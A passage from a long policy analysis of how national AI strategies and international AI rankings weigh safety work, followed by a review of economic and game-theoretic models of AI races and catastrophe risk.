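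Other governments have also set numerical targets. Saudi Arabia's 2020 National Strategy for Data and AI aims for a place among the top 15 countries in AI by 2030 and for 20,000 data and AI specialists. Uzbekistan has tied its target to a specific index. Xinhua's *Uzbekistan aims to rank among top 50 countries in AI readiness* (2026) reports that the government wants to rise from 62nd to the top 50 of a global AI readiness index by 2030. This is presumably the Oxford Insights index, in which Egypt has reached 51st, so Egypt may be one of the countries Uzbekistan has to overtake.

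A target tied to a named index is easy to check, but the result is partly outside the government's control. Uzbekistan could do everything it has planned and still fall if enough countries ranked near it did more. It could also gain several places because the compilers changed how they weight one of the measures. British officials will meet their target if they buy enough chips, whatever other countries do.

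Aiming for a place in a ranking also gives its compilers influence over public spending. Uzbekistan plans to expand its computing infrastructure to reach its targets, which include $1.5 billion worth of AI software products and services. It already has a $24 million cluster, and there is a proposal to spend another $70 million. Whether chips are the cheapest way to gain twelve places depends on what the index rewards. If the compilers gave points for testing models or staffing a safety institute, the government would have a reason to pay for those too, even if it had no particular interest in AI safety.

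Poorer countries may still have good reasons to use a ranking. It gives a ministry with few analysts a free assessment that foreign investors and lenders will recognise. However, the country risks replacing its own priorities with the compilers'. Uzbekistan may need Uzbek-language tests of medical chatbots more than a larger cluster, but a ranking of nearly 200 countries is unlikely to have an indicator for such tests.

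### What recurs across strategies

The targets above come from a handful of countries, and governments write about much more than they measure. One broader study examines what policies mention, and another examines which indicators they use.

In their November 2026 report, Liu and Turobov, at Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, divide the AI supply chain into 137 elements, from helium to data centre capacity, grouped in 14 layers. They recorded which elements appear in 117 policy documents, then compared the results with countries' actual positions. The documents cover most of 47 countries and territories, plus the EU and the OECD.

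About a third of all references concerned just four elements:

- public subsidy and state investment
- standards and governance venues
- the hosting and governance of data
- specialised and national datasets

At the other extreme, a third of the elements never came up. Liu and Turobov argue that governments see the "finish line", familiar things such as large language models and capital investment, but overlook the materials, chip design, packaging and networking hardware behind them.

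Of the four popular elements, standards and governance venues come closest to safety work. A standard for testing AI systems can help evaluators a great deal, but governments also join standards bodies to help their exporters, and counting references doesn't show which motive applies. The framework covers what a country needs to build and run AI, so it isn't designed to measure attention to safety. But if governments overlook chip packaging because nobody sees it in the finished product, they may well overlook safety testing for the same reason.

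The other study, *Identifying relevant indicators for monitoring a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025), looked more directly at which indicators governments use. Pelissari, Suyama and colleagues wanted to improve the monitoring of Brazil's strategy. They took 56 indicators from a research organisation linked to the Brazilian science ministry and looked for them in the strategies of 13 countries, which became 12 when South Africa turned out not to have one. They then sorted the indicators by how the number of countries using each one compared with the average.

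Nine indicators, none of them about safety, were found to be highly relevant: companies using AI, AI patents, AI researchers, AI papers, research collaboration networks, postgraduates in AI, postgraduate programmes in AI, programming courses, and AI skills that employers ask for in job advertisements.

The starting list could explain this, since it mostly covers adoption, research, training and jobs. But Pelissari and colleagues also searched the five strategies that relied most on indicators, those of Germany, Argentina, Canada, South Korea and Mexico, for indicators missing from the list. In Canada's they found funding for AI start-ups, the number of AI companies, national and government spending on AI, the migration of people with AI skills and public sentiment about AI. In the others they found supercomputing capacity, scholarships and open datasets. None of the five had an indicator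 for models tested, incidents or safety researchers. The closest addition the team proposed for Brazil is "Ethical pillars in AI".

This is fairly good evidence about an earlier generation of strategies. Most of the documents date from between 2016 and 2021, before ChatGPT and before any country had an AI safety institute, so it would have been surprising to find many safety indicators. Many had few indicators of any kind. India's, from 2018, had none, and Britain's left them for later. The study also has at least one error, describing China's 2017 plan as having no quantitative metrics although the plan set targets for the size of the AI industry.

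Pelissari and colleagues recommend indicators that are easy to collect and update. This is sensible advice for a ministry with a small budget, but it favours things agencies already count, such as patents and degrees, over harm avoided. Some measures of safety work, such as staff numbers, would also be easy to collect. The Japan AI Safety Institute reported its own staff numbers and those of its three counterparts abroad in two sentences.

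## What the international rankings contain, and how much of it is safety

A government that aims for a place in a ranking lets the compilers decide part of its strategy, and the compilers of the main AI rankings have given safety work very little weight. Stanford's index is the clearest case. Its 2024 version gives responsible AI 5.7% of the score and measures it by counting conference papers. *The State of the Art of Existing AI Indexes* (Puerta Pereira, 2025) describes nine indices. Two have titles about values, the Global Index on Responsible AI and the AI and Democratic Values Index, and none has a title about safety.

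### How a composite index works

Compilers first choose indicators, which usually come in different units. Nobody can add exaflops to people, so the compilers rescale each indicator, most simply by setting the lowest country at 0 and the highest at 1:

rescaled value = (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

They then multiply each rescaled value by a weight and add up the results.

Suppose an index has only two indicators, public compute and the number of government staff who test AI models. Across the ranked countries, compute ranges from 20 to 520 exaflops and testing staff from 0 to 200. Norland and Sudmark, two invented countries, would score as follows.

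| | Compute (exaflops) | Rescaled | Testing staff | Rescaled | Score if safety weighs 10% | Score if safety weighs 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norland | 420 | 0.8 | 40 | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Sudmark | 270 | 0.5 | 160 | 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.65 |

Norland leads comfortably when safety has a weight of 10%, ties at exactly one third, and trails at 50%, although neither country has changed.

The weights also affect which way of raising a score is cheapest. Suppose safety weighs 10% and Norland wants a higher score. Hiring 20 more testers would add 0.01, and so would buying about 5.6 exaflops of computing power. Britain expects to pay roughly £2.5 million per exaflop for its research supercomputers. At that price the chips would cost about £14 million, or £700,000 for each of the 20 testers hired instead, so hiring would be cheaper, at least for the first few years. Even a small weight can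 therefore give a government a reason to do safety work, if that work is cheap compared with other ways of raising its score. An index with no safety indicator gives no such reason, so whether an index includes one may matter more than how much it weighs.

Adding up scores lets a country offset a weakness with a strength. Norland could dismiss all its testers and recover the lost points with about 11 exaflops. GAO points out that compilers can instead require a minimum level on every indicator. Under that rule, Norland would rank low without testers, however many chips it bought. GAO also advises analysts to recompute a ranking with different weights and methods to see whether the order changes.

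### Stanford's index

*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) compares 36 countries on 42 indicators, grouped into eight pillars. Research and development has 28.6% of the weight, the economy 22.9%, infrastructure 17.1%, and policy and governance 11.4%. Responsible AI, education and public opinion have 5.7% each, and diversity has 2.9%.

The responsible AI pillar has six indicators. Each counts a country's submissions on responsible AI to one academic conference, such as NeurIPS, one of the largest in machine learning. The topics include security, safety, privacy, fairness, transparency and data governance, so a paper on bias in hiring software counts as much as one on catching a deceptive model. The research pillar includes citations, which are some indication of quality, but the responsible AI pillar counts only submissions. It also leaves out work that isn't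 submitted to a conference, which would include most of an AI safety institute's testing of unreleased models.

Three measures of how people talk about AI on social media also have a combined weight of 5.7%. The number and speed of a country's supercomputers count for 8.8%. Whether a country has a national AI strategy counts for 4.4%, so a country without one could gain 4.4 points out of 100 by publishing one.

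Four senior members of the Stanford team each proposed weights, and the index uses the median. They considered responsible AI relatively important, but gave it a low weight because the data cover some countries much better than others and because the pillar may overlap with research. They included it partly to encourage other researchers to develop better measures. However, a government has little reason to collect better data on something that hardly affects its rank. Anyone can change the weights with sliders on the website, though a minister who quotes the country's rank will presumably use the default.

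A weight of 5.7% could still matter in the middle of the table. In the 2023 ranking, Britain in third place had 27.2 points and Singapore in tenth had 18.2, so a country could in principle climb several places on responsible AI alone. In practice it would struggle, because a full score requires as many submissions as the United States, which has the most, and a small country can't match that total. It would have a better chance in the version of the ranking that adjusts for population.

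Private investment is a more extreme example of the same problem. American AI companies attracted $67.2 billion in 2023, and Chinese companies, in second place, attracted $7.8 billion. After rescaling, China gets about 12 points out of 100 for investment, and every lower-ranked country gets fewer. A mid-sized country could double its private investment and barely change its score.

When a country has no figure for an indicator, the compilers give it the median of all countries. A country whose true figure is worse than the median therefore scores higher if no figure exists than if its government publishes an accurate one.

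The following year, *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) extended the data to 2024 and cut the number of indicators. AI Spectrum India's *India ranks third in Global AI Vibrancy Index* reports 23 indicators in seven pillars, with education, workforce and diversity merged into one talent pillar. Responsible AI is still a pillar, according to Al Majalla's *The global AI race heats up*.

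India rose from fourth to third in that edition, overtaking Britain. AI Spectrum India says the talent pillar suits India's growing strength in AI skills and hiring, so some of the rise may be due to the new method. Uzbekistan runs the same risk with its own target. Stanford HAI plans another update by the end of 2026.

### The Observer, IMF and Oxford indices

The Global Artificial Intelligence Index, which The Observer took over from Tortoise Media, is the largest of the main rankings, with 122 indicators for 83 countries by Fattorini and colleagues' count. Two items in GAO's list of the 2024 edition's contents relate to safety work: a cybersecurity score, and whether the country sits on the AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which writes technical standards. If all 122 indicators had equal weight, these two would make up 1.6% of the score.

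The compilers track government activity closely, but mostly planning and spending. They check whether a country has an AI minister, whether its strategy covers ethics and whether a senior member of the government signed it. They count public spending on AI, on compute and on training a national model, but GAO's list has no indicator for public spending on safety. Countries also get credit for having a government body devoted to AI, and an AI safety institute might qualify. Another indicator is the share of people who think AI is harmful, and a country presumably scores lower when that share is higher, whether or not the concern is justified.

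The International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes an AI Preparedness Index for 174 countries. One of its four parts is called "regulation and ethics", but the only IMF indicators that GAO's tables list under governance are the effectiveness of the government and how well the legal system adapts to digital business models. AI does not appear in any of the index's 29 indicators, which include fixed telephone lines, the reliability of the post and average tariffs. The closest indicator to safety work is the number of secure internet servers. This selection is defensible for an index of how well an economy could absorb a new technology, and it includes social protection, which would help people who lose their jobs.

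Oxford Insights rebuilt its Government AI Readiness Index for the 2025 edition, which has 69 indicators in six pillars: policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience. Governance and ethics shared one of ten dimensions in the older version, so the subject now takes up more of the index. But "governance" and "resilience" are broad terms that could cover privacy law and ordinary cyber defence as easily as tests of frontier models. The 2024 edition had two items related to safety work: a cybersecurity score and data governance that supports "safe and equitable" AI.

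| Index | Size | Items closest to safety work | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2024 version | 42 indicators, 36 countries | Submissions on responsible AI to six conferences | 5.7% of the score |
| Observer (Tortoise), 2024 | 122 indicators, 83 countries | Cybersecurity score; seat on the ISO committee | 2 of 122 indicators |
| IMF | 29 indicators, 174 countries | Secure internet servers | 1 of 29 indicators |
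| Oxford Insights, 2024 | About 40 indicators, over 180 countries | Cybersecurity score; safe and equitable data governance | 2 of about 40 indicators |

Cybersecurity appears most often, probably because other organisations already publish scores for it. It counts as safety under the broad definition, but a country can have excellent cybersecurity without anyone there checking what an AI model might do.

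### How much the rankings disagree

The rankings don't all measure the same thing, so they don't give governments a single target. Levy Yeyati (2025), in *Are we ready for AI?*, compared the scores that countries receive in different indices. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one rises as the other falls. Across five indices, the four above and the OECD's broader one on digital policy, the average correlation was 0.47. It fell to 0.33 when Levy Yeyati added two newer indices on governance, the Global Index on Responsible AI and the AI Governance International Evaluation Index (AGILE). An appendix attributes the fall to AGILE alone, so 0.33 is best treated as approximate.

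The scores fall into two groups, which the averages obscure. The Oxford and IMF scores have a correlation of 0.93, and the Tortoise and Stanford scores 0.88. Scores from different groups agree much less. The correlation between the IMF and Stanford scores is only 0.32, and the Tortoise and OECD scores are practically unrelated, at 0.05.

Wealth may explain part of this. Levy Yeyati found that income per head and being in Latin America or the Caribbean together account for 43% of the variation in IMF scores and 39% in Oxford's, but under 3% in Stanford's. The Oxford and IMF indices in effect measure state capacity and internet access, and rich countries usually have both. The Stanford and Tortoise indices cover AI companies, researchers and models, which are concentrated in a few places.

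As a result, the same country can rank near the top of one index and far down another. Estonia is 5th in the IMF index and 32nd in Tortoise's, while India is 4th in Stanford's and 65th in the IMF's. Either government could choose the more flattering ranking for its press releases.

Some disagreement is natural, since the indices have different purposes and cover different countries and years. But they disagree even where they are meant to measure similar things. When Levy Yeyati compared only the research and innovation parts of six indices, the average correlation was still only 0.58.

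The most striking figure for safety is a correlation of −0.44 between Stanford's index and the Global Index on Responsible AI. Taken at face value, it means that countries with more AI activity tend to be less responsible about it. But the figure may be unreliable. It covers at most the 36 countries in Stanford's index, and it seems at odds with Levy Yeyati's own data. In that data, the United States has by far the highest Stanford score shown and ranks fifth of 138 for responsible AI, while Britain ranks third in Stanford's index and fourth for responsible AI. Two countries that score high on both indexes should pull the correlation up. The same table also ranks the United States 17th in Stanford's index despite its top score, which must be an error, and there may be others.

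Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show that AI activity crowds out safety work. The Global Index on Responsible AI is based on human rights, and a country could score badly on rights while funding plenty of research on model safety, or the reverse.

### "Invest for the index"

Levy Yeyati's most serious charge is that governments "invest for the index" instead of for their citizens. They publish strategies, chase patents and set up showy institutions to raise their scores, and neglect useful work that wouldn't.

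Some examples suggest that governments shape AI policy to improve their rankings. The United Arab Emirates created high-profile AI ministries and recruited foreign talent, partly to rise in innovation rankings, according to Levy Yeyati. Saudi Arabia wrote a target rank into its strategy. Several Latin American countries published AI strategies, often in English, to be more visible in indices such as Oxford's, with almost no budget to carry them out. The Latin American example is the strongest, because an unfunded strategy in a foreign language is hard to explain as domestic policy, though Levy Yeyati calls that evidence anecdotal.

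The other examples have simpler explanations than the influence of rankings. The Emirates would probably have wanted AI researchers even if nobody had ranked countries. Levy Yeyati also suggests that good scores for regulatory foresight reinforced the EU's ambition to regulate AI, but the EU had plenty of its own reasons. Brazil and Chile both invested in ethics and rights although, as Levy Yeyati notes, this did little for their rank, which suggests that rankings weren't driving those investments.

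Economists have run causal tests on some older rankings, but none of this is such a test. Until someone runs one for AI rankings, the charge is only plausible.

If it is right, it is not entirely bad news for safety, because compilers could use the same temptation to encourage model testing.

Levy Yeyati proposes a different remedy, an index that doesn't rank countries. Every country would report on the same foundations, such as infrastructure and skills, and then choose among extra modules for innovation, economic transformation, social resilience and development. Governments would set their own priorities after consulting companies and citizens. This would remove the temptation to chase a rank. But no module covers testing models, and a government that cares little about safety could choose modules that barely cover it.

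### The American framework

The US Congress asked for its own way to judge the country's position in AI, and GAO published a framework in May 2026. Analysts can adapt the framework to lawmakers' questions, but it does not rank countries. It has four pillars divided into 15 factors, one of which is responsible practices.

To find out which factors matter most, GAO sent a survey to more than 200 experts, and 57 replied. Each named the three factors most important for developing AI and the three most important for deploying it. For development, research came first by a wide margin and data second. For deployment, the answers were more evenly spread. The survey is a reasonable guide to what specialists think makes a country competitive, but it provides little evidence of how much they value safety, because GAO asked about competitiveness.

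GAO justifies responsible practices by the same criterion, arguing that trust speeds up deployment. It adds that standards for testing and evaluating models can increase trustworthiness. An analyst could reasonably argue for funding evaluation on this basis, though the argument is weaker for tests that slow deployment.

GAO distinguishes drivers, which cause success, from signals, and tells analysts to draw their policy options from drivers. Under responsible practices, the only driver it names is data privacy law. It counts compliance with laws and standards as a signal, along with public attitudes to AI. An analyst who followed the framework closely would therefore find it easier to recommend a privacy law than a programme of model testing.

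GAO's tables offer about 320 indicators for analysts to choose from. On a generous reading, six of them touch safety work:

- a score on a cybersecurity index
- the number of secure internet servers
- conference submissions on responsible AI
- data governance that supports safe and equitable AI
- participation in the ISO committee on AI
- participation in setting standards for AI and digital technology

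That is about 2%. The two indicators on standards overlap, and the two on security mostly concern ordinary computer systems. GAO says the AI workforce includes "testers and evaluators", but no indicator in the tables counts them. At least three indicators could count against a country that required safety tests: the burden of government regulation, the time companies spend dealing with regulations, and regulatory barriers to using data.

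The choice of sources explains much of this. GAO took its indicators from seven existing frameworks, including the four rankings above. It mentions the Global Index on Responsible AI and a review of AI and democratic values only in a footnote, as examples of work on "specific attributes" of AI. Seventeen of the 28 indicators for responsible practices appear in a UNESCO questionnaire about how ready a country is to use AI ethically. Many of them record only whether a law or policy exists.

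GAO asks analysts to consider what could go wrong, such as rising demand for electricity, lost jobs and cyberattacks on AI systems. Analysts may include ways of reducing these harms "where appropriate", but they don't have to.

The White House claims that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards. GAO's report includes a relevant scenario, in which analysts rank countries by their ability to influence those standards. GAO agrees that a large market helps a country, because others may adopt its companies' practices. But it argues that countries are more likely to adopt standards based on sound science and practical experience, which supports the view that good tests are themselves a source of influence. Yet the scenario's indicators include research spending, papers, patents and notable models, and none covers the quality or number of a country's test methods.

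### Laws on paper or working capacity

Indexes built to score governance can be expected to cover safety better than general AI rankings do. The Global Index on Responsible AI covers government commitments and capacities in up to 138 countries, across 19 subjects. AGILE covers 40 countries with 43 indicators in four pillars: the level of AI development, the governance environment, governance instruments such as laws and strategies, and the effectiveness of governance.

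China, the country that matters most to American policymakers, ranks 1st in AGILE and 32nd in the Global Index on Responsible AI. One reason may be that AGILE's score includes AI development, which a large AI industry would raise. China's lead over the United States in AGILE is 0.2 of a point, too small to mean anything. But no reasonable margin of error would explain the gap between 1st and 32nd, so the two teams must define "good governance" quite differently.

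The Global Index on Responsible AI and AGILE are both meant to measure documents separately from action, so it is possible to check whether the two go together. In the Global Index, the correlation between a government's frameworks and its actions is 0.74, according to Levy Yeyati's tables. In AGILE, the correlation between governance instruments and effectiveness is only 0.29, which would mean that a country's laws and strategies account for less than a tenth of the variation in how well its governance works.

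Comparing the two indices supports the same conclusion, since AGILE's effectiveness score has almost no correlation with the frameworks the Global Index records (0.04) and a modest one with the actions (0.39). The samples are small (at most 40 countries), and "effectiveness" depends on what the AGILE team chose to count. Still, this is the best available evidence that an index of laws would be a poor guide to what a government can do. EU member states' slow start in designating authorities to enforce the AI Act is consistent with this.

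Even a good score for effectiveness would not show that a country can evaluate a frontier model. Evaluation takes specialists, computing time and access to models before release, and a country could enforce its privacy law well without any of them. Compilers could easily start an indicator for this capacity with the staff numbers that the Japan AI Safety Institute has already collected. The usual rescaling would give Japan (about 30 staff) a score of 0 out of 100, the United States and the EU (60 each) 18, and Britain (200) 100.

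The usual way would not reward Japan for expanding, though. If Japan doubled its staff to 60, the minimum would also rise to 60, so Japan would still score 0, and the United States and the EU would fall from 18 to 0 without losing any staff. The compilers could avoid this by including the many countries that have no institute, which would set the minimum at 0. Doubling its staff would then raise Japan's score from 15 to 30, and a government with no staff would gain points from its first hire.

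## What formal models predict when one kind of work is measured and another is not

The rankings count chips and papers far more carefully than they count the people who test models. Economists' standard model of an employer who rewards only part of a job doesn't always predict that the rest of the job suffers.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) uses the example of a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect creative thinking and writing in favor of the basic skills on the test. Both sides can be right, because a reward affects how people divide their time as well as how hard they work.

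### A reward for half the job

Suppose an agency puts effort x into capability work, which the government measures, and effort y into safety work, which it doesn't. For each unit of x the agency gets a reward a, such as a larger budget. Its staff also care about safety for its own sake, and value each unit of y at b. The total effort costs them

cost = x²/2 + y²/2 + kxy

The first two terms mean that each kind of work gets harder the more of it the agency does. The number k, which lies between −1 and 1, describes how the two kinds of work affect each other. If k is positive, they compete, perhaps because both need the same engineers, and more capability work makes safety work harder. If k is negative, they are complements, as when a new supercomputer is open to safety researchers.

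The agency chooses x and y to make ax + by − cost as large as possible. It adds effort to each task until another unit would cost as much as it brings in:

a = x + ky

b = y + kx

Putting x = a − ky into the second equation gives b = y + ka − k²y, and so

y = (b − ka) / (1 − k²)

With b fixed at 1, raising the reward for capability from 1 to 1.5 has these effects:

| | Capability work (x) | Safety work (y) |
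|---|---|---|
| The two compete (k = 0.5) | 0.67 → 1.33 | 0.67 → 0.33 |
| No connection (k = 0) | 1.0 → 1.5 | 1.0 → 1.0 |
| Complements (k = −0.5) | 2.0 → 2.67 | 2.0 → 2.33 |

The same reward halves safety work in the top row and raises it by a sixth in the bottom row. In the top row, safety work stops once the reward reaches 2, though the staff care about safety as much as they did at the start.

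The main question about any leadership metric is therefore whether doing more of the measured work makes safety work harder or easier. That depends partly on policy, since reserving time on a public supercomputer for safety researchers lowers k.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also worked out how large the reward should be. If the government can measure capability exactly, the best reward in this example is a = B₁ − kB₂, where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the public of another unit of capability and another unit of safety. When both are worth 1, the best reward is 0.5 if the tasks compete (k = 0.5) and 1.5 if they are complements (k = −0.5). If they compete and safety is worth more than twice as much as capability, the best reward is negative, so the government should discourage the work it can measure. In a stricter version, where the unmeasured task is essential and every hour spent on one task comes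 out of the other, Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the employer should pay a fixed wage with no reward for results. The fixed wage works only if people will do some of the unmeasured task without extra pay.

Another remedy is to give the tasks to different people. A separate safety institute with no capability work would put in y = b = 1 whatever the government paid for capability. That is more than the 0.67 from one institute doing both tasks if they compete, but well below the 2.0 if they are complements, because capability work would no longer make safety work easier. Splitting CAISI's two jobs would make sense only if its comparisons of foreign and American models take more from its danger tests than they contribute. A separate institute would still compete with companies for staff, so the split would not bring k to zero.

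Some evidence suggests that firms behave as the theory predicts. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronics companies, which tended to employ their own sales staff where they found it hard to measure what each person sold. The statistical studies of business rankings, patents and papers address whether government targets have similar effects.

### A race with a disaster at the end

The multitask model has one agency and no rivals, whereas leadership is relative to others. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability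 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Each team then chooses its best level of safety given what the others are doing. Armstrong and colleagues solved this for three cases, which differ in what teams know about capability. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when µ = 2, so that skill can matter twice as much as skipping every precaution:

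| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity raises the risk, and so does adding teams in this example. Surprisingly, information raises it too. A team that knows nothing can't tell whether cutting a corner would change the result. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes only the precautions its lead over the runner-up allows. Armstrong and colleagues show that this safety level equals the lead divided by e, the level of enmity. With enmity at 1, a leader ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster, while a leader ahead by 1 or more takes every precaution.

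A published scoreboard is information of this kind. Its effect depends on the gap it shows, so it could make a government careful one year and reckless the next. The model also has exceptions in which making capabilities public can lower the risk. With two teams, µ = 0.5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 78% when capabilities are private and 67% when they are public.

The choice of metric also matters. Counts of researchers or chips are closer to c, the capability a country starts with. A benchmark score is closer to c − s, capability minus precautions, because a developer that skips precautions has more time and computing power to raise its score. In the model, a score of 1.2 could belong to a very capable team that took most precautions or to a weaker team that took none, and nobody could tell which from the score alone.

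### When it helps to know a rival's strength

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the top score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. If two states have performance levels k₁ and k₂ (capability minus safety, as before), the first wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.72, and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. At m = 0, the result is a coin toss. At m = 6, a competitor with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time, and one with a lead of 0.5 wins about 95% of the time. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one.

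When states publish their capabilities, those that discover they are far apart compete less, but those that discover they are close cut safety to get ahead. In the high-enmity example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, publication makes the race riskier only when m, the decisiveness of the race, is above about 6. In a less decisive race, close rivals gain too little from cutting safety, so publication makes the race safer.

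They illustrate this with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, apparently hoping that the United States would give up. The claim was impossible to check and the US Air Force believed it was well behind, so the Americans built faster. By 1961 they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 was a public demonstration by a close rival, and the United States hurried its own delayed satellite programme and reached orbit four months later.

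These cases illustrate the model but can't test it, since there is only one case for each combination of public or private information and a large or small gap. The missile case is still a useful warning about leadership metrics, because the buildup was a response to a wrong number.

Nobody knows the value of m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states treat a race as more decisive when they expect rapid progress and are confident about the technical route. If so, a ranking that did no harm when AI seemed far off could become dangerous as officials grow more certain that more chips will produce better models.

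### Slowing down where a rival can see it

In those models everyone chooses a safety level once. Real competitors watch each other and adjust, which can reverse the conclusion about information.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, but both firms can keep to a safe pace because each fears how the other would respond if it sped up. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome can be stable. Hidden progress makes restraint harder because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

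*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), by the same economists, models firms that can permanently stop racing. If each firm learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain. Learning faster usually helps, but when the firms trust each other only moderately, it can tempt each to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops first. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that both models may also apply to the United States and China.

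The information in a metric therefore matters as much as whether the metric is public. A ranking shows who is ahead, which can tempt close rivals to cut corners. A record of who has slowed down, or who tests models before release, lets a rival reciprocate. Public benchmarks are a poor source for such a record because they mostly cover released models and miss those a company is still using privately.

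The closest thing to direct evidence on behaviour is a laboratory game. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants and asked them to choose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. Each unsafe choice increased a player's chance of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

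The preregistered hypotheses failed. Unsafe play was about as common with a maximum risk of 90% as with 60%, and a player's general appetite for risk didn't predict it. A later search through data on 338 participants showed that people were more likely to play unsafe after their opponent had just done so, with the odds nearly doubling in the fullest statistical models. The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, was weaker, and was statistically significant in one of those models but not in another. The setback also hit only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hit everyone. The experiment is modest evidence that seeing a rival act recklessly makes people more reckless, and weaker evidence that falling behind does.

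### Money, chips and the number of competitors

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. In the model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It can also lower the risk when there are few firms, because they can put more into safety, but it raises the risk once the number of firms passes a critical point. A government that subsidises chips could therefore make AI safer when few firms compete and more dangerous when many do.

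The formal model also gives a reason to build a national AI model. A public project that put safety before speed could lead private competitors to be more cautious, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. But a public project meant to win a place in a ranking would add to the competition.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes two reasons companies develop AI too fast. They compete for a commercial prize, and each bears only part of the danger its speed creates. In Gan's main scenario, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Applying the same limit to the share of computing power each company uses for capability research would lengthen the transition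 to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 4.1%.

Those figures follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of competition so that the companies would race at the assumed speed. Competition for the prize explains 65% of the difference in risk, averaged over the two orders in which one can remove the causes. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, that share falls to 44%.

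Requiring every company to use a quarter of its computing power for safety, five times the baseline, would lower the risk in the main scenario only from 75% to 53.6%. Slower development would lower it much more. Gan makes the same criticism of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed, so each still gains as much as before from going faster. Publishing a government safety score beside the capability scores would also leave that incentive unchanged, though it could still lead to more safety work.

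### Does safety cost speed?

Armstrong and colleagues calculate a team's score by subtracting its safety from its capability, so their model assumes a trade-off between the two. If they had added safety instead, every team would take full precautions, because precautions would improve both its chance of winning and its chance of avoiding disaster. The race would then be harmless regardless of how many teams took part or how much they disliked each other.

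Other models depend on the same assumption. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the arms race as a prisoner's dilemma if alignment slows the growth of capability. Each side then does better by racing whatever the other does, and both end up worse off. By contrast, Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a model by Stafford and others in which investment in safety and investment in research progress are complements.

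Only some safety work helps a company compete. A company that makes its model more reliable can expect to sell more, but waiting a month for outside evaluators delays a release by a month, and long-term alignment research may not increase sales for years. The race models fit the last two cases much better than the first. They are most useful for judging how a metric affects time-consuming testing and long-term alignment research, and may badly mislead a government about reliability work.

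### Countries are not single players

Most of these models describe teams or firms. Applying them to countries means treating a government and all its companies as one player, and some papers do so explicitly. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) has each state choose between pausing completely and racing with a 15% risk of catastrophe, arguing that this reflects how governments decide. Yet the American plan funds tests of frontier models while also removing obstacles to building them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes a two-player race, which it considers consistent with the rivalry between the United States and China, but acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may also be players.

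The simplification hides the option of restraining competition among American companies. Krishnan's metric, the market share of American technology, is the same whichever American company makes the sale, so Washington could restrain that competition without losing its place, provided that foreign rivals were far enough behind. The companies would struggle to do this alone. In Gan's model, one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all of them, because its rivals only partly match its slowdown.

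### Is there a race?

All the race models assume a prize for coming first. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that there is no such prize, or at least none that lasts. AI competition has no finish line, unlike the space race, which ended with the Moon landing. A country could secure a permanent lead only by crippling its rival, and Arbel and Tokson doubt that officials who talk of winning mean this.

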